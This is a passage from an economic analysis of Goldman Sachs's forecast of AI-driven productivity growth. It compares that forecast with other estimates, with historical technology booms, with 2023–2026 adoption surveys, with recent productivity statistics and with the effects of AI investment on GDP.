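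Today's models can do much more, which weakens his doubts about capability, but his doubts about adoption have held up better. On the June 2026 podcast he said that most employers still lack reliable, easy-to-use applications built on the models, except in programming, where the models are already good and users know how to check the output. Thompson said on the same podcast that a task may remain uneconomic to automate because the AI needs access to the right records, or because the task requires so much accuracy that the system would be expensive to run.

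The 23% is probably too low for office work, since one general language model can handle thousands of different tasks, while a computer vision system often needs its own cameras and training. But it is too optimistic to assume that AI will automate every exposed task within ten years. If half of exposed tasks are worth automating by then, Acemoglu's calculation gives a TFP gain of about 1.2%, more than double his estimate but still far below Goldman's. The rest of the difference comes from larger savings on each task, extra output from workers who keep their jobs, and new work for those who lose theirs.

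### Other forecasts

Cunningham collected forecasts made between 2023 and 2025, but they cover different regions and kinds of productivity. To make them comparable, the table below converts labor productivity figures to total factor productivity (TFP) by multiplying them by two-thirds, as the World Bank did. It includes forecasts from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries; the International Monetary Fund (IMF); a study for the European Central Bank (ECB); and the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania.

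| Forecast | Region and original figure | TFP gain (points a year) |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu (2024) | US: TFP up 0.53–0.66% in ten years | 0.05–0.07 |
| Penn Wharton (2025) | US: productivity up 1.5% by 2035 | 0.15 |
| IMF (2025) | Europe: productivity up about 1% in five years | 0.2 |
| ECB study (2025) | Euro area: TFP up 2.9% in ten years | 0.3 |
| OECD (2025) | US and UK: 0.4–1.3 points a year of labor productivity | 0.3–0.9 |
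| Aghion and Bunel (2024) | Median of 0.68 points a year of TFP | 0.7 |
| Goldman Sachs (2023) | US: 1.5 points a year of labor productivity | 1.0 |
| Baily, Brynjolfsson and Korinek (2023) | US: 2.8 points a year of labor productivity | 1.9 |

Goldman's estimate is near the top of this group. The World Bank puts the midpoint of the published estimates at 0.6 points. Its economists also calculated that adopting electricity raised European TFP growth by about 0.9 points a year, and that information technology later raised US TFP growth by about 0.5. Goldman's forecast therefore requires generative AI to raise productivity growth by slightly more than electricity did in Europe.

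The low estimates are not fully independent, because they share assumptions. The IMF used Acemoglu's method with his figures of 19.9%, 23% and 27%. Penn Wharton also assumed that only 23% of exposed tasks would be profitable to automate, although its cost savings rise from 25% to 40% over the coming decades. If the computer vision study behind the 23% figure is a poor guide to language models, all three forecasts are too low.

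The OECD's economists used a different method and included an effect that reduces AI's contribution to growth. If AI makes some services much cheaper, a growing share of spending can move to work that AI does not improve, such as haircuts or nursing. Average productivity growth then slows because the slow sectors make up more of the economy, an effect economists call Baumol's growth disease. Goldman's published calculation does not adjust for this, which is a good reason to expect a lower total than the bank's task count implies.

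Baily, Brynjolfsson and Korinek forecast larger gains than Goldman because they expected AI to speed up innovation as well as existing work. They assumed that it would make office and professional workers 30% more productive. These workers account for about 60% of the economy, so total productivity would rise 18% over ten years. Faster research would then add a further percentage point to annual growth indefinitely. Goldman's 2023 calculation leaves out this boost from faster research. AI's progress since then makes the boost more plausible, but new discoveries still take time to raise output across the economy.

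Some models produce much faster growth. Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh simulated an economy in which AI can do all human work within 20 years. In their simulation, growth reaches about 18% a year and wages eventually fall by about 85%. A model by Epoch AI reaches growth of 30% a year by 2035 under its standard settings. These are rates of total economic growth. The two-thirds conversion does not work for them because it assumes labor keeps its usual share of income.

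The Epoch model differs from Goldman's forecast more in how much investment follows automation than in how much work AI automates. In the Epoch model, growth can exceed 20% a year when AI has automated only 30% of useful tasks, not much more than Goldman's 25%. But the model also allows investment in computing to grow about fiftyfold, to more than 10% of world GDP, so that the economy can keep adding AI workers. Goldman's economists assumed only enough new capital to support a 15% rise in output. Cunningham notes that Ege Erdil, the lead author of the Epoch paper, does not expect 30% growth in the United States over the next ten years and thinks growth that fast will take longer.

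## When the gains would arrive, and the comparison with electricity and the personal computer

The task count doesn't show when the gain would arrive, so Hatzius and colleagues looked at the electric motor, which they dated to about 1890, and the personal computer, which they dated to 1981. Both are general-purpose technologies, meaning that businesses use them across most of the economy. In both cases, they wrote, a productivity boom began about 20 years later, when roughly half of US businesses had adopted the technology. Annual labor productivity growth was then around 1.5 percentage points higher for ten years.

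The forecast starts its ten-year gain at the adoption threshold because the earlier gains began there. The 1.5 points from the task count also look less surprising because electricity and the personal computer each seem to have added the same amount.

### Why the earlier gains took decades

The economic historian Paul David explained why the gains from electricity were delayed in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). A steam-powered factory had one large engine that turned long shafts running through the building. Belts connected each machine to a shaft, so machines had to stand where the shafts ran. Factory owners at first replaced the steam engine with a big electric motor and kept the shafts, which changed little. The large gains came when they gave each machine its own motor, which let them arrange machines in the order of the work and put up lighter, single-story buildings. But the change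 required redesigning the factory and retraining the workers, and an owner with a working steam plant had little reason to hurry.

Many businesses may be at the same early stage with AI. Some lenders use it to review documents and check loan applications. In *The AI Moment?* (2026), Mary Daly, president of the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, compares this to installing an electric motor and leaving the factory floor unchanged. She expects the larger gains to come from firms that redesign the whole process.

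Reorganization also distorts productivity statistics, making them understate progress at first and overstate it later. Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson called this pattern the "productivity J-curve". Suppose a firm's 100 employees make 100 units a year. One year, 10 of them stop production work to redesign the firm around a new technology, and output drops to 90. Measured productivity falls by 10%, because statisticians don't count the redesign as output even though it is a valuable investment. The next year all 100 return to production and make 112 units. Measured productivity jumps by 24%, twice the true improvement of 12%.

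A column from RIETI, a Japanese research institute, describes a possible case of this. The productivity gains that firms credit to AI don't match the gains implied by their own revenue and employment figures, probably because some output arrives late and revenue does not yet reflect better quality.

### How far the analogy holds

Two cases are weak evidence for a general rule, and the 20-year lag depends on which dates one picks. Daly dates electricity's strong productivity growth to 1920–1940, starting about 30 years after Goldman's date for the motor. The San Francisco Fed's *Have We Entered an Era of High Productivity Growth?* (2026) puts the computer boom in the mid-1990s and early 2000s, starting only about 15 years after 1981.

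The starting dates are just as flexible. IBM launched its PC in 1981, but Apple had been selling personal computers since 1977. Daly counts from the discoveries of Faraday and Henry in the 1830s and gets a lag of nearly 100 years for electricity. Researchers laid the foundations of AI in the 1940s and 1950s, deep learning took off around 2012, and ChatGPT came out in 2022. A 20-year lag would end around 2032 if counted from the rise of deep learning, and in 2042 if counted from ChatGPT's release.

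Daly notes that deregulation, globalization and stable food and energy prices also helped the US economy in the 1990s, so computers probably didn't account for the full 1.5 points. The World Bank attributes 0.5 points a year of TFP growth to information technology, about half of what 1.5 points of labor productivity growth would imply. Goldman's economists also chose two technologies they already knew had preceded a boom, so their comparison leaves out any technology that spread widely without one.

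The match with the task-based figure is weaker support than it looks, because the two estimates are not independent. The task count yields a total gain of about 15%, which becomes 1.5 points a year only when spread over ten years, the length of the historical booms. If the economists had spread the gain over 20 years, the estimates would not have matched. The total also depends on their judgments about difficulty and displacement. The history does show that an economy can speed up by 1.5 points for a decade, but not whether AI will cause such a speed-up.

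### Why Goldman expected AI to spread faster

Counted from ChatGPT's release, the 20-year rule gives a date of about 2042. Yet when Goldman Sachs added AI to its official forecasts in October 2023, it expected a measurable effect on US GDP from 2027 and on other economies from 2028. These dates do not quite conflict, because the bank expected only a tenth of a percentage point in 2027, while the full 1.5 points a year would start at the adoption threshold. But even a small national effect within five years would be much faster than with the electric motor or the PC.

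The main reason for expecting this was that generative AI is easy to use, since people can give it instructions in ordinary language. Hatzius and colleagues compared the change to the move from typed commands to Windows, which brought the personal computer to the mass market, and noted that ChatGPT passed a million users in five days. This is good evidence that individuals will try AI quickly, but much weaker evidence of how fast companies will reorganize, and slow reorganization held back the gains from electricity.

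A better argument is that AI reaches most offices through computers and internet connections they already have, whereas electricity needed a new grid. AI does need new data centers, though. In a Goldman Sachs interview about a year after the forecast, Briggs said that more chips, network capacity and electricity had to come first, followed by applications built for particular kinds of work. About 5% of companies were using generative AI in regular production at the time. Executives who saw its potential still worried about privacy and security, knew too little about it, or feared spending heavily on an early version. Most expected a significant effect on their business in three to ten years, and few expected one sooner.

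Hatzius and colleagues also calculated the effect of slower adoption. The same total gain would add 0.7 points a year to productivity growth if it took 20 years to arrive, and 0.5 points if it took 30. GDP ends up about equally high in every case, but after ten years it would have gained only about 5% in the slowest case, instead of 15%. Growth of 0.5 points a year is equivalent to about 0.3 points of TFP growth, the same as the European Central Bank study's forecast. A forecaster could therefore accept Goldman's entire task count and still arrive at one of the more cautious estimates by assuming a 30-year rollout.

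### How many businesses use AI

The US Census Bureau sends a survey to 200,000 businesses every two weeks. *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026) reports that in September 2023, 3.7% of them had used AI in the previous two weeks to produce goods or services, and that the share was about 10% by late 2025. The figure then jumped to about 18% because the Bureau broadened the question to cover any business function, not because AI use grew.

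AI use, as measured by the broader question, has kept rising. Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a consultancy's tracker of the Census data, gives 17.3% for early November 2025 and 24.6% for the two weeks to 4 October 2026. That is a rise of about 8 percentage points a year. At that pace, half of US businesses would be using AI near the end of 2029, and Goldman's ten years would run from about 2030 to 2040. Adoption often speeds up midway, so the share could reach half earlier.

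Comparisons with later figures may be harder. *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (Willison, 2026) reports that, following an executive order, the survey has asked about "Super Intelligence or SI" since 19 October 2026, with a note that this was formerly called AI.

Other counts are much higher. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Australia for *Firm Data on AI* (2026). The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) describes results from Ramp, a corporate card issuer that tracks spending on AI companies' services.

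| Measure | Date | Share using AI |
|---|---|---|
| Census Bureau, all employers | October 2026 | 24.6% |
| Census Bureau, firms with 250 or more employees | October 2026 (average of six surveys) | 40.7% |
| Ramp, businesses paying for AI | September 2026 | More than half |
| Yotzov and colleagues, four countries | Early 2026 | 69% |

Much of the difference comes from which firms each source counts. Most US employers are very small, and the Census figure gives a corner shop the same weight as a bank. The Culled Criterion's *Census Data Show AI Spreading Inside Firms Before It Shows in Layoffs*, an AI-assisted news article, reports Census Bureau research which found that 18% of firms used AI around the start of 2026, but that these firms had 32% of employment. Ramp's data cover only businesses that use its services, which are not a random sample of the economy. Its index also misses free tools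 and AI features inside other software, so it can understate use among those businesses.

The 2023 forecast does not make clear which measure of adoption should count. For electricity, Goldman's adoption chart tracked manufacturing, the sector that motors changed most. The bank later described the threshold as half of *affected* businesses. By that definition, construction firms and restaurants count for less, and AI is closer to the threshold than it is by the Census average.

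But a firm can use AI without changing how it works. The executives in Yotzov and colleagues' survey used AI for an average of only 1.5 hours a week, and nine in ten said it had had no effect on employment or productivity at their firm over the previous three years. Well over half of these firms had adopted AI and very few had gained from it, which is strong evidence against assuming that the gains begin once half of businesses have adopted it. The executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years. That is just under half a percentage point a year, about the same as in Goldman's slowest adoption case.

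### US productivity since ChatGPT

US output per hour was 2.1% higher in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. It has grown 2.2% a year since late 2019, compared with 1.5% between 2007 and 2019, according to the Times of Oman's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026). Productivity is therefore growing faster than the 1.5% Goldman used as its starting point, but much more slowly than the 3% it forecast for the decade after widespread adoption. The 3.6% in the Times of Oman headline is an annualized rate for a single quarter, and such rates swing widely. The Bureau of Labor Statistics put growth at 5.2% in the third quarter of 2025 and 0.3% in the first quarter of 2026.

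In February 2026 the US government cut its estimate of the jobs added in 2025 from 584,000 to 181,000, while output had kept growing at a healthy pace. From this Brynjolfsson estimated that productivity grew by about 2.7% in 2025, nearly double the average of the past decade. He credits AI with much of the improvement. Fortune (2026) quotes his view that the US is moving from the investment phase of the J-curve into a "harvest phase". The Decoder points out that Brynjolfsson co-founded an AI consulting firm.

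The timing suggests that AI is unlikely to be the main cause of the acceleration in productivity. The St. Louis Fed's *Nonfarm Business Sector* (2026) shows productivity growing 2.1% in 2023, 2.9% in 2024 and 2.3% in 2025, which is below Brynjolfsson's early estimate. Growth was fastest in 2024, when only about one firm in twenty told the Census Bureau that it used AI, and has since slowed while adoption has risen. Some employees were using ChatGPT without their managers' knowledge, so the survey missed part of the effect, but probably not enough to explain a national acceleration.

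Employers may instead be getting more out of their existing staff. Indeed Hiring Lab, the job site's research arm, argues that workers are producing more in the same weekly hours while receiving a shrinking share of output. It doubts that the trend can continue once employers have used up the slack.

The San Francisco Fed's measure of total factor productivity (TFP) helps to test this, because it adjusts for how intensively firms use their workers and machines. It has grown only modestly, while labor productivity has risen strongly. Hamza Abdelrahman and Andrew Foerster, economists at the bank, used a statistical model to estimate the chance that the US had entered a period of high productivity growth by the end of 2025, and got 57% using labor productivity and 21% using TFP. They think investment has so far given workers better tools without making the economy more efficient overall. Goldman's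 forecast depends on both, since TFP accounts for 9.2 percentage points of its 15% gain.

Still, the figures looked much the same at the start of the computer boom. When Abdelrahman and Foerster ran their model on data only up to 1997, labor productivity again gave a stronger signal than TFP, but neither was conclusive. Daly recalls that official data in 1995 and 1996 showed no acceleration, and that later revisions showed one had already begun. Weak TFP growth in 2026 is therefore a reason not to credit AI yet, but poor evidence against a coming boom.

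In March 2026, Goldman economist Ronnie Walker wrote that the bank still saw no "meaningful relationship between productivity and AI adoption at the economy-wide level." But among companies that had measured AI's effect on particular tasks, the median gain was around 30%, mostly in customer support and software development (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Goldman finds ‘no meaningful relationship between AI and productivity’*).

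Both findings can be true. If customer support and programming make up 5% of all work, and a quarter of that work gets a 30% boost, national productivity rises by less than 0.4%. Spread over a few years, that gain would be too small to see in the statistics. The 30% figure also probably overstates AI's benefit, because companies with good results have more reason to publish them. Only 10% of S&P 500 companies gave a figure for any specific use of AI, and only 1% gave one for its contribution to earnings.

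### The investment boom and what follows it

Building data centers can raise GDP before anyone becomes more productive by using them. In *Will AI Investments Pay Off?*, Wells (2026) describes how St. Louis Fed researchers divide AI's contribution to growth into computing equipment, software, research and development, and data center construction. All of this is spending on making and running AI. The 7% forecast is for the extra output that comes from businesses across the economy using it.

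Investment in AI has grown much faster than Goldman expected. In 2023 Hatzius and colleagues thought US investment in AI could approach 1% of GDP by 2030. Lichtenberg reports that by March 2026 analysts expected the largest cloud companies alone to invest $667 billion that year, 62% more than in 2025. That is about 2% of US GDP, although some of the money goes abroad and not all of it is for AI.

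Goldman estimated that AI investment would add only 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points to US GDP growth in 2026, because so much of the equipment is imported. If a US company buys $100 million of chips from Taiwan, investment and imports both rise by $100 million. Statisticians subtract imports when they calculate GDP, so the total doesn't change. Only spending on US production, such as construction work or US-made equipment, adds to GDP.

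The same estimate weakens a popular explanation for the productivity figures. *Nonfarm Labor Productivity Growth* (2026), from the fund manager GSFM, argues that AI investment raises output while requiring little labor, so output per hour rises even if AI makes nobody better at their job. The arithmetic is sound, but a net contribution of 0.1 or 0.2 points is too small to account for much of the recent growth.

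Investment also adds to growth only while it is increasing. If a country raises its AI spending from 1% to 2% of GDP and buys everything at home, GDP grows by an extra percentage point that year, but keeping spending at 2% adds nothing further to growth. Lichtenberg reports that in October 2026 Hatzius expected the boost from the AI boom to peak in late 2026 or early 2027. Part of that boost comes through the stock market, where gains in AI shares had made households wealthier and raised their spending by about 0.25% of GDP over the past year, more than Goldman's March estimate for the investment itself. Hatzius also attributed higher interest rates to AI-related borrowing and large government deficits, and thought these rates would eventually reduce GDP by 0.6% if they lasted.

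Hatzius expects AI investment to "ultimately pay off in terms of higher productivity and economywide profits", partly through job losses that would hurt the economy in the near term. Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, wrote in the same week that AI had so far brought "zero financial payoff to corporate America outside of tech." Inflation-adjusted revenue per worker and profit margins were rising at the seven largest technology companies and flat at the other 493 in the S&P 500. The companies spending heavily on AI were mostly those with venture capital, while mainstream firms had begun to treat it as a cost to cut.

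Flat margins are weak evidence against a productivity gain, since competition can force companies to pass savings on to their customers. Flat revenue per worker is stronger evidence against Goldman's forecast because it is close to a measure of productivity. But under the J-curve, revenue per worker would also be flat at firms that are still reorganizing, and Slok acknowledged in February that AI might follow such a curve. His figures would be much stronger evidence against the forecast if they stayed flat after mainstream companies had rebuilt their work around AI.
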